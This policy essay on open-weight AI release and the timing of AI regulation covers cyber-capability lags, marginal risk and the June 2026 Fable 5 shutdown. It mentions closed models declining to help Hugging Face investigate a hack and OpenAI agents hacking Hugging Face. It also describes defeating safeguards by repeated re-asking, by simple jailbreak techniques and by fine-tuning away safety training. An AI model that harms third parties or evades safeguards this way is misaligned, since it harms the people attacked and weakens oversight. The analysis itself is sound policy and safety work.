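On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Two months later the Chinese developer Z.ai prepared to publish the weights of GLM-5.3, a model trained to find security flaws. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it could not control how people modified or used the model (Axios, 2026, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*). If GLM-5.3 then turned out to be far more dangerous than expected, neither Z.ai nor any government could switch it off.

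The worked example gives an irreversible step like this a score of −60 in the fast future. Whether that score is roughly right depends on how much a single release adds to what attackers can already do.

### What a developer gives up

People who use a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer controls. The developer can watch for misuse, block suspicious requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. People who download the weights run the model on their own machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible".

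Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that Z.ai had given GLM-5.3 systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is part of the weights. Anyone who runs a private copy can leave out the other two, and can often reverse the training with a little more training.

Safeguards on open-weight models can be easy to bypass even when nobody has altered the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques all failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, but government testers had similar experiences with other open-weight models. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's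 hacking tasks, for example, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

A developer that discovers a problem after releasing a model's weights can publish a safer version, but people who want the unsafe version will keep it. A government can order websites to remove the weights, but this would do little to stop people willing to ignore the order.

Released weights can become less dangerous over time, though, even if they remain available permanently. A model that can break into today's web browsers becomes less dangerous as people update them, and defenders can use newer models to find the remaining flaws. Old weights stay dangerous where the target changes slowly, as with a water utility that runs 20-year-old software, or hardly at all, as with the human body's vulnerability to a virus. They would also stay dangerous if people could keep making the model more capable.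 Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who favours openness, writes in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that attackers can already do some of this by stripping out a model's safety training and adding training that makes it better at hacking. Pre-release tests therefore measure the least that a published model will be able to do.

A policy of openness is easier to reverse than a release. A legislature that permits open release this year can forbid it next year, and a developer can keep its next model closed. These decisions don't affect copies already in circulation, but they do affect the models that would be most dangerous under short timelines, which don't exist yet. Narayanan and Kapoor can fairly say that their advice to favour openness "for now" concerns a reversible policy.

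The last model published before a government ends its policy of allowing open-weight releases is usually the most capable one. If ending the policy takes two years, and METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, models' time horizons will grow about a hundredfold in the meantime. A government that relies on being able to reverse its policy therefore has to decide to end it well before it sees the model it would block.

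### How far open models trail closed ones

The availability lag, the time between a capability's appearance in the best closed models and its appearance in open-weight ones, determines how long defenders have to prepare. AISI measured this lag for hacking using 70 short tasks and several simulated computer networks. The tasks covered four levels, from technical novice to expert, and models had five attempts at each task. Models had to attack the networks without help. One network, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. Compromising it completely takes 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. For each open model, AISI looked for the closed model that did about as well and counted the months between the two releases.

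Epoch AI, a research organisation, instead combined about 15 existing cyber benchmarks into an index. Most of these benchmarks test whether a model can build an exploit, a working method of taking advantage of a known flaw. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used this index to assess GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities.

| Test | Open-weight model | Did about as well as | Lag |
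|---|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| Short tasks | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| Simulated networks | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| Index of benchmarks | GLM-5.3 | The best closed models 6 to 7 months earlier | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, so the gap narrowed over the following year. Epoch AI's later figure doesn't show whether the gap has since widened or kept narrowing, because the two organisations used different tests. AISI treats its results on the simulated networks as the weaker evidence, since it has few such networks and can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also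 placed GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 in hacking.

The measured lag can vary a lot by task. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known vulnerabilities. That was higher than the leading American models it was compared with, which would mean there was no lag. However, Z.ai had trained the model on this kind of work, and finding a flaw is easier than exploiting it.

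In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3 a few days before its Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, planned to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. But Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models.

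Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in April, so Kimi K3 was only about three months behind in completing the attack at least once. It was further behind in reliability, since the best closed models succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten. An attacker who can make ten attempts may care more about whether a model can succeed once than about how reliably it succeeds. But the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so ten attempts against a real company would be much riskier.

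Cost is another reason to worry about the first standard, because a capability often becomes cheaper, as well as harder to monitor, when it reaches open weights. A full run on one of AISI's networks cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far.

AISI warned in July that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would match the large jump in hacking ability that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. Fasano and colleagues judged in September that GLM-5.3 could, like Mythos Preview, build complete exploits on its own, less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Closed models have already made the next jump. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models broke into a better-defended network, with no deliberately planted way in, on every completed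 run, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. GPT-6 Astra was on Epoch AI's general index by 23 October, when Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, listed it as joint leader. If open models stay four to seven months behind closed ones, people will be able to download a comparable model by some time between February and May 2027.

The delay may be shorter outside hacking. Raschka (2026) compared general scores in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the best closed models on 3 December, and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

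The gap in ability can grow even if the lag in months stays constant. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a model four months behind handles tasks about half as long as the leader's, and one seven months behind handles tasks about a quarter as long. Faster progress doesn't by itself change how much time defenders have, but it means they have to prepare for more capable models by the end of it. Only defenders with access to the closed models can make use of the lag. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations, and everyone else had to wait for another model or for their suppliers to fix the flaws.

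### What a single release adds

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, which is the harm a release adds beyond what people could already cause with closed models, older open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. The paper found that research at the time was insufficient to measure this risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons.

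Marginal risk determines *L*, the loss that waiting avoids in the fast future. The earlier threshold for acting now, *b* / (*b* + *L*), was about 4% with *L* at 45 and *b*, the loss from waiting in the gradual future, at 2. If rivals will publish equivalent models anyway, waiting avoids very little. Lowering *L* to 1 raises the threshold to 2/3, or about 67%, so even someone who thinks the fast future slightly more likely than not should publish.

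The best argument for releasing a model that worries people is that others will release a similar one anyway, which is often true for developers that trail the leaders. But the argument is incomplete, because a rival's release also supplies most of the benefits. If users can download an equally good model from someone else next month, they lose a month by waiting. If *b* shrank in the same proportion as *L*, the threshold would stay at 4%. The argument therefore supports release only if there is some benefit in being the developer that releases the model.

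Just Security, a policy journal, published the argument that shutting down American open-weight development probably would not slow China, and would instead lead universities, start-ups and foreign governments to build on Chinese models. That is a real disadvantage for Washington. A government in Nairobi or Brasília that only wants a good open model might see almost no disadvantage, and would then set a much lower threshold for restricting open models based on the same facts.

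The argument is also much weaker for the developer in front. If Anthropic had published Mythos Preview in April, it would have removed a lag of nearly five months, because nobody else had an equivalent model to publish. That lag hardly matters in the gradual future, but in the fast one it could be a large part of the time available to prepare.

Releases that each carry a low marginal risk can add up to a high total risk. If each of ten successive models gives attackers 10% more ability than the one before, attackers end up with 2.6 times the ability they started with. Someone therefore has to compare each new model with a fixed starting point as well as with its predecessor.

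### Why one cautious developer may change nothing

Suppose that *n* developers can each build a dangerous model, and that each independently publishes it with probability *q*. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*.

If five developers each independently have a 10% chance of publishing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If one of the five promises never to publish and keeps that promise, the chance falls to 34%. If one of the others is certain to publish, it is 100% whatever the rest do. Because nobody can take a release back, the risk accumulates. If the original five each have the same 10% chance in each generation of models, the chance of at least one dangerous release over three generations is 79%.

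The formula treats the developers as independent, which they aren't. Sharing the same evidence would make them more likely to hold back together, so the chance of at least one release would be lower than 41%. Imitation makes them less likely to hold back, since a developer that sees a competitor publish has less reason to refrain.

This can happen even if no developer is reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analysed groups whose members all mean well but judge an action differently. In one example, scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. Most of them think publishing the discovery is too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the others can no longer keep it secret. When any member can act alone, the most optimistic one decides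 for the whole group, and that member is often the most mistaken.

The risk that someone publishes a harmful model rises quickly with the number of developers who could. Suppose that publishing a model would do one unit of net harm, and that each developer's estimate of its value has a random error with a standard deviation of one unit. A single developer would wrongly judge publishing beneficial 16% of the time. With five developers, at least one would make this mistake 58% of the time, and with 20 developers, 97%. If the five agreed to publish only when most of them thought it wise, the risk would fall from 58% to 3%.

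Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend something similar, in which people defer to the group or to a shared procedure before acting alone. Among AI developers, this would need the agreement of companies in at least two rival countries, and Z.ai published GLM-5.3 because it disagreed with American companies about who should have such tools. If publication is in fact beneficial, letting many developers decide for themselves also protects society from a group that is wrongly afraid, so people who are confident that openness helps defenders have no reason to want a vote.

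### The case for openness

Defenders of computer systems have had good reasons to want open models. When agents running on OpenAI's closed models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face asked leading American models to help it investigate, but their safeguards made them decline. It used GLM-5.2, an open model, instead. Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.2, reports that its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the total were critical or high-severity. It also offers to scan code for volunteer open-source maintainers.

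Saxe argues more generally that AI helps defenders more than attackers. He says defenders outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and can examine their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation by traditional means, so in his view AI adds less for them than for defenders who are losing. He points out that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for several years without transforming crime. He wants closed models to be widely available but monitored, and he wants American developers to publish more open models too. His argument is weaker for open models, because they lack that monitoring. His claim about skilled attackers also leaves out unskilled ones, who gain the most from a model that does the difficult parts for them.

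Openness has benefits outside security. AISI notes that organisations can run open models without sending data to anyone and adapt them to their own work. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, needs access to the weights. A provider also can't change or withdraw a model that its users hold. When all of Anthropic's customers lost access to two models on the same day in June because of a letter from the Commerce Department, a hospital that had built its systems on an open model would have been unaffected.

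Nobody can take open weights away once they are released, which protects both the hospital in that example and a criminal from a government order. No technical improvement will protect only the hospital, so the choice to release a model's weights has to depend on how dangerous the model is.

### Whether restrictions can hold

Narayanan and Kapoor call nonproliferation brittle as well as harmful. A restriction on weights lasts only as long as every capable developer obeys it and nobody steals the weights. If each of the same five developers had a 10% chance of publishing in each generation of models, the restriction would have a 59% chance of surviving one generation and a 21% chance of surviving three. The chance of failure rises over time because more developers become capable as training costs fall. When the restriction fails, it fails completely, and a society that relied on it may have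 neglected its other defences.

According to Lawfare, one proposal in Washington would make companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter against broad restrictions. A liability rule would make misuse somewhat harder for casual attackers, who rely on hosting services because GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters and few people own the hardware to run it. But a well-funded attacker would rent or buy the hardware, while law-abiding businesses would lose a tool they use for defence.

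An article in Just Security argues that export controls on a country's own open models would force developers to verify every user's identity, which is incompatible with open access, and would still do little about misuse at home. Khawam, however, argues that such controls can work at the right chokepoints, though he agrees that developers lose control of a model once they publish it. A legal rule therefore makes most sense before publication, when only the country where the developer works can easily enforce it.

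Some proposals are less drastic. An article in Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea, but says there is no reason to exempt their developers from duties to reduce risk that apply to everyone else. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, suggests combining better safeguards, preparation by society and new standards. Both proposals are compatible with most of what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Both would reduce the harm from ordinary open models but do little about a model so capable that no acceptable safeguard exists.

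Restriction is too brittle to depend on, but it should not be dismissed for that reason, since a restriction that fails after a year still provides a year of delay. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview, called Project Glasswing, could only have a temporary effect, but during those months selected defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. A year of delay is not worth weaker competition if society has decades to adapt, but it matters much more if strong AGI is two years away, because it is half the remaining time.

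### Lambert's second thoughts

In early October 2026, Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, concluded that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview in April. He based this on GLM-5.3, which had been open for over a month with, in his view, little visible effect. He expected more security incidents, but as an acceleration of existing problems rather than a new kind of problem.

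The industry then went through what people in it called "Black October", a wave of disclosures of critical flaws in widely used software. On 30 October, Lambert (2026) returned to the question in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* He largely stands by his view but says he is nervous about it. He concedes that "fine" was the wrong word for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period, and gives more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted one. He now expects an expensive, forced change in how the industry builds and maintains software. He still thinks some warnings were exaggerated, such as the podcaster Rob Wiblin's claim that Mythos in criminal hands would be "an actual disaster".

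October's events are hard to use as evidence for either side. Defenders are often the first to find the flaws that are disclosed, so a surge in disclosures may mean that defence is working. The counts also don't record which models people used, and closed models could find the same flaws. Lambert reads reports of exhausted emergency responders as a sign that the system is coping. That is possible, but responders would also be exhausted if it were starting to fail. Records of which models attackers used in actual incidents would be better evidence, but there are few so far. In August the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

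Lambert's best argument is that several things must go right for an attacker to cause real harm. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build an attack on the Firefox browser, for example, but a criminal using it would still have had to lure people to a malicious website. This is a good reason to think *L* was modest for GLM-5.3. The argument is weaker for later models, because AISI's Zero Energy test required a model to carry out the whole sequence on its own, and two closed models have now done it. Lambert was writing about one level of capability and wasn't discussing strong AGI, so a government would be wrong to extend his claim to it.

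### Four ways to handle a capable model

A developer with a capable new model can publish its weights immediately or after a delay, publish only models below some level of capability, or keep the weights and give vetted defenders access. Each of these choices is a mistake in at least one of the three futures.

| Option | Gradual future | Uneven future | Fast future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Usually right | A mistake for models well ahead of existing open ones | The worst mistake of the four |
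| Release after a fixed delay | Small cost, small benefit | A mistake if defenders need longer than the delay | A mistake, because release still follows |
| Release below a capability threshold | A mistake if the threshold stays fixed while defences improve | Probably the best option, if the tests are good | A mistake if the threshold rises to match competitors |
| Access for vetted defenders | A mistake if it becomes permanent | A mistake if only large organisations qualify | The least bad option |

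Z.ai delayed the open release of GLM-5.3 by two weeks, during which selected security partners could use it in controlled environments. It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and modify them. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this with OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their strongest models for hacking tasks and have set no date for lifting that requirement. Two weeks extends a lag of four to seven months by about a tenth. The delay also seems to have done little to strengthen the safeguards, since Anthropic's team easily got past them a month later.

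A delay would be worth more if it depended on an event, such as maintainers fixing the flaws the model had found. The developer would also have to wait until users had installed the fixes, because a model can work backwards from a published fix to an attack, as *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) showed. A delay preserves option value only if the developer is prepared to cancel the release, and a developer that sets a fixed date has already decided to go ahead.

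A capability threshold avoids this, but somebody has to choose the test. Kimi K3 would have passed a rule against running its own code on a target in ExploitBench, where it had no successes in 41 tries, but failed a rule against completing a simulated attack on a company, which it did in one run in ten. There was also little time. Moonshot AI released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July, and the two governments' preliminary assessment appeared only four days before that, on 23 July. Since people can improve a model after downloading it, the threshold should be some distance below the level that officials fear.

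Developers will also want to define the threshold relative to the best open model already available, because the marginal risk of a release is then low by definition. This works in the gradual and uneven futures, but in the fast future it lets the least cautious developer in the world raise the limit for all the others with each release.

Vetted access is the only one of the four that a developer can fully reverse, because the developer keeps the weights. But it leaves out the small hospitals and two-person software projects that Z.ai says it wants to help. They were not among the organisations that qualified for Project Glasswing, and they will still be exposed when an equivalent open model appears. The International Center for Law & Economics argues for a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. Permanent vetting would also give a few companies more power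 by letting them decide who gets the tools to defend themselves.

In the uneven future, a developer that restricts its best model has about four to seven months to bring in smaller defenders. It should start with those that depend on nobody else to protect them. In the fast future, the same programme would still leave many people exposed, but the developer could widen it, narrow it or shut it down within a day, as Anthropic did in June.

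## Light regulation before harm and the time it takes to tighten it

Unlike publishing a model, passing a light law is reversible, because a legislature can later replace the law with a stricter one. Light regulation therefore appeals to governments that don't know how fast AI will advance. They can begin with modest ex-ante rules, such as a duty to publish a safety plan, and add testing or approval requirements if the danger grows. This approach works only if the stricter rules are in place before the danger arrives.

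*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three current bills in the US Congress on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, and rates the SAFE AI Act the strongest. This discussion draft, by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block models that seem unacceptably dangerous. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, which Hashim and colleagues see as its biggest problem.

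### Where the time goes

Before a stricter rule can bind anyone, officials have to recognise the problem, legislators have to pass a law, and a regulator has to be set up and start enforcing it.

Policymakers can recognize a risk suddenly, but usually after the capability behind it already exists. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that the Trump administration dismissed concerns about national security risks from AI for months. The debate shifted only after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026.

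Legislation is less predictable. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took seven weeks to turn a discussion draft into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. The LessWrong post *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* called that fast for Congress on any subject. Passing a bill is harder than introducing one. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

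The European Union's AI Act shows how long preparation can take after a law has passed. The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. Its duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, and its duties for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The postponement itself took about eight months to pass and took effect six days before the first of the original deadlines.

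If METR's doubling time of 3.6 months holds, a delay of *t* months multiplies the length of tasks AI can handle by 2^(*t*/3.6).

| Delay | Length | Doublings | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of most SAFE AI Act measures | 18 months | 5 | 32-fold |
| EU duties for high-risk uses | 16 months | 4.4 | 22-fold |
| EU duties for AI in regulated products | 12 months | 3.3 | 10-fold |

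A 32-fold increase would take the longest public time horizon from 27 hours to 864, or about 22 working weeks. If Congress also needed six months to pass the SAFE AI Act, the total delay would be two years, long enough for roughly a hundredfold increase. The regulator would still have to investigate its first case and defend it in court.

These figures extrapolate a trend in task length, and a model that handles tasks 32 times as long isn't 32 times as dangerous. Task length is an especially poor measure of the harms covered by the European duties, because the harm from a biased hiring tool has little to do with how long a software task it can finish. The figures also depend heavily on the doubling time. At seven months, METR's estimate in early 2025, task length would increase only sixfold during an 18-month delay.

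At the current pace, the length of tasks AI can complete grows by about 21% with each month of delay, whichever stage the delay occurs in. A government can therefore save time at whichever stage is easiest to shorten. It can draft rules and hire evaluators before it knows whether it will need them, though it can't speed up the evidence that a problem exists.

If the president signed the SAFE AI Act in December 2026, most of it would take effect 18 months later, in June 2028. The AI Futures Project calculates that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive by about then, so in the fast future most of the Act would probably take effect too late to govern the automation of AI research. In the gradual future, 18 months of preparation would be reasonable.

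Passing a light law can also make a strict one less likely. In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could end the political opportunity to pass stronger rules. The draft would arguably even have made stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is today. Anthropic said it would revise the draft, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

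Hashim's worry is plausible, since legislators are rarely eager to return to a subject they have just dealt with. But a light law can fund evaluators, reporting channels and standards that a later law will need. The effect of a light law depends on whether it creates a working regulator or only the impression that Congress has solved the problem.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, a government can easily change its course but cannot foresee which changes will be needed. By the time the harmful effects are clear, the technology is so embedded in daily life that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British royal commission in the 1900s concluded that the worst problem with motor cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

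People who want early regulation tend to cite how hard it is to control a technology once it is established, while those who want to wait cite uncertainty about its effects. Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct and finding ways to discover mistakes quickly, rather than concluding that regulators should always act early or always wait.

Short timelines make this advice harder to follow. The period in which a government understands the danger and can still control it easily may be shorter than the time it takes to pass a law. Legislators in December 2026 can't know which abilities of 2028's models will matter most, but they have to write a law at about that time if it is to bind those models.

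### The case for restraint

A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, argues that Narayanan and Kapoor's thesis implies that safety laws passed now would solve the wrong problems. Narayanan and Kapoor draw an analogy to the first Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about how to prepare for an industrial world but couldn't have predicted electricity or computers.

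The EU's experience supports the case for light regulation before harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* recounts how the 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use, and how legislators then had to scramble to cover generative models. A chatbot that can screen job applicants, write code and discuss symptoms doesn't fit neatly into categories based on use. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht treats the Act as a warning against regulating early to become a leader in regulation. But Leicht also opposed a proposed moratorium on AI rules, because governments might need to act urgently at any point.

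Even deliberately general wording can fit new technology poorly. An article in Lawfare points out that the US Copyright Act of 1976 covers works fixed in any medium "now known or later developed", and that courts have still struggled to apply it to AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that, as a principle, legislators should do less and judges should adapt existing law case by case, because early legislation has hidden drawbacks such as biased enforcement and industry capture of the regulator. This approach probably suffers most under short timelines, since a court usually has to wait until someone has been hurt and has sued.

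Kapoor and Narayanan also object to strict rules on grounds of liberty. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they identify three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention. It restricts people because of harm that officials anticipate but nobody has demonstrated. It burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, such as companies whose tools criminals misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency declarations or executive orders. The more of these marks an intervention has, the stronger the justification it needs.

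They give two precedents. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that, in its first draft, would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information online. Congress eventually passed a narrower version that applied only to people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime. In the second case, the government put export controls on encryption software, proposed backdoors that would let it read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released an encryption program. Court rulings and executive action later rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

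The encryption case supports light regulation even more strongly than its advocates suggest, because the export rules of the 1990s went on doing damage long after the government had dropped them. In 2015 researchers disclosed the FREAK attack, which worked because many websites still accepted the deliberately weak keys that those rules had required.

Kapoor and Narayanan don't oppose every restriction. They describe voluntary testing before release as fairly low on the scale of extraordinary measures, and say it could give defenders time to prepare. They also regard export controls on AI chips as modest. But they fear that restrictions will escalate. Enforcing nuclear nonproliferation has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although nuclear weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no such physical bottleneck, so they expect a government serious about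 nonproliferation to keep adding restrictions, starting with licences, then bans on open weights, then perhaps limits on where researchers can travel. They reasonably ask advocates of strict rules to state in advance where they would stop.

Their three marks count heavily against restricting a model because strangers might misuse it, but much less against rules on how a company controls its own agents. When OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, the harm was real and OpenAI was running the agents. If Congress responded by requiring developers to contain their agents, the law would bypass nothing and would burden the party responsible. Much of the SAFE AI Act consists of such rules, including one that makes developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties.

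Resilience also needs legislation, which is a more serious difficulty. Kapoor and Narayanan say it requires polycentric governance, in which many separate decision-makers work together, and they admit that the US federal government is bad at this after decades of accumulating veto points and procedures. As of May, they could find no concrete federal action even on transparency, auditing and legal protection for safety researchers, which both camps support. They conclude that the government should get better at normal policymaking. That would be good however AI develops, but it seems unlikely to happen within two years.

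### Thompson's objection

The essay was a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who accepts half of the normal-technology thesis. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) calls the original essay one of the wisest pieces about AI and agrees that ordinary economic growth and unemployment below 5% fit the thesis well. He then asks what follows if the thesis is wrong. He writes that cars changed the world but did not turn themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses. He cites Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's estimate that AI has a 60% chance of reaching recursive self-improvement by 2028.

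Thompson thinks AI is abnormal because its risks surprise even the people who build it. Kapoor and Narayanan quote him as saying that treating AI as abnormal "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations", including rules that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. They reply that he never specifies those regulations, and that defenders coped with earlier tools that were much better than people at finding security flaws.

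If dangerous abilities appear without warning, people will recognize them late, and a government that starts legislating only then will act even later. That is a good reason to have some law in place beforehand. But it is hard to write a detailed law in advance when nobody can list the abilities it should cover. Thompson's argument therefore supports giving the government a general power to act quickly more than it supports banning any particular list of products.

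The two sides also disagree less about attacks than the word "normal" suggests. Kapoor and Narayanan expect slow diffusion to make changes in jobs gradual, but they don't claim it will do the same for misuse.

### The Fable 5 shutdown and licensing without a law

Strict rules can also be hard to undo, even unwritten ones. On 12 June 2026, after reports that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, the Commerce Department issued an order that led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide. Anthropic reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The company objected that other available models could already do what the researchers had made Fable 5 do, and more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic restored access to Fable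 5 on 1 July, after 19 days.

The order had all three marks of an extraordinary intervention. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called it the worst version of a licensing regime, because the decision followed no agreed threshold and came after customers were already using the model. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog explains why export-control law was also a poor fit. In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a Biden-era rule that would have created a control category for model weights, so it had to improvise when it wanted to restrict a model thirteen months later.

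When the order was lifted, Anthropic had to limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations, and it agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. At the government's request, OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and it waited until July for approval of a broad launch. Yet the president's executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the framework that followed as voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), written from a very different political position, reached the same conclusion in June.

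An informal system like this is harder to challenge than a formal one. An article in Just Security argues that courts would quickly block a mandatory permit system that Congress had not authorised. But a company that agrees to a request has no order to appeal against. Outsiders also could not examine the criteria, because the administration had still not published its framework by 13 October (Conner, *The Many Open Questions*, 2026).

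Secrecy makes abuse easier too. The Center for American Progress imagines an administration that secretly gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and denies it to the other party's. The James Madison Institute similarly warns that any regulatory choke point will become a political tool for whichever administration inherits it.

Some effects abroad may outlast the system itself. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic relations, says the shutdown hurt cyber defenders and angered Europeans. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, a paper by France's Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes the shutdown as the moment when the American "kill switch" became real. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* cites reports that the restrictions encouraged AI development elsewhere, particularly in Asia. Even if Washington lifts an order quickly, foreign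 governments will remember that it was able to impose one.

This history supports Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about escalation. It is also a reason not to leave a gap in the law, because the administration acted anyway, using a tool meant for something else. Without a carefully designed power, frightened officials may improvise one.

### Four designs compared

Designs for regulating a model before it causes harm differ mainly in how much remains to be done once officials see a danger.

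| Design | Example | Steps left once officials see a danger | Main risk if AI is gradual | Main risk if AI is fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | Federal statutes in December 2026 | Pass a law, build a regulator, enforce | Avoidable accidents | Control comes too late or is improvised |
| Disclosure only | State laws in California and New York | Pass a stronger law, expand the regulator, enforce | Some paperwork | Officials learn of a danger they can't stop |
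| Dormant powers | Emergency orders in the SAFE AI Act | Make a finding and issue an order | Political misuse | The finding comes too late |
| Approval before release | MONITOR Act | None, if the model is awaiting release | Slower access to useful models | Dangerous use inside the company before release |

Requiring disclosure is the least burdensome binding rule. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks. Such a requirement helps officials recognize problems sooner but barely shortens the other delays. It works well in the gradual and uneven futures, where officials have time to act on what they learn.

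Dormant powers have no effect until an official makes a specified finding. They remove most of the delay, because Congress has already passed the law. If the finding took one month, task length would grow by about a fifth in that time, compared with a hundredfold over six months of legislating and 18 months of preparation. A power that officials never need does little harm.

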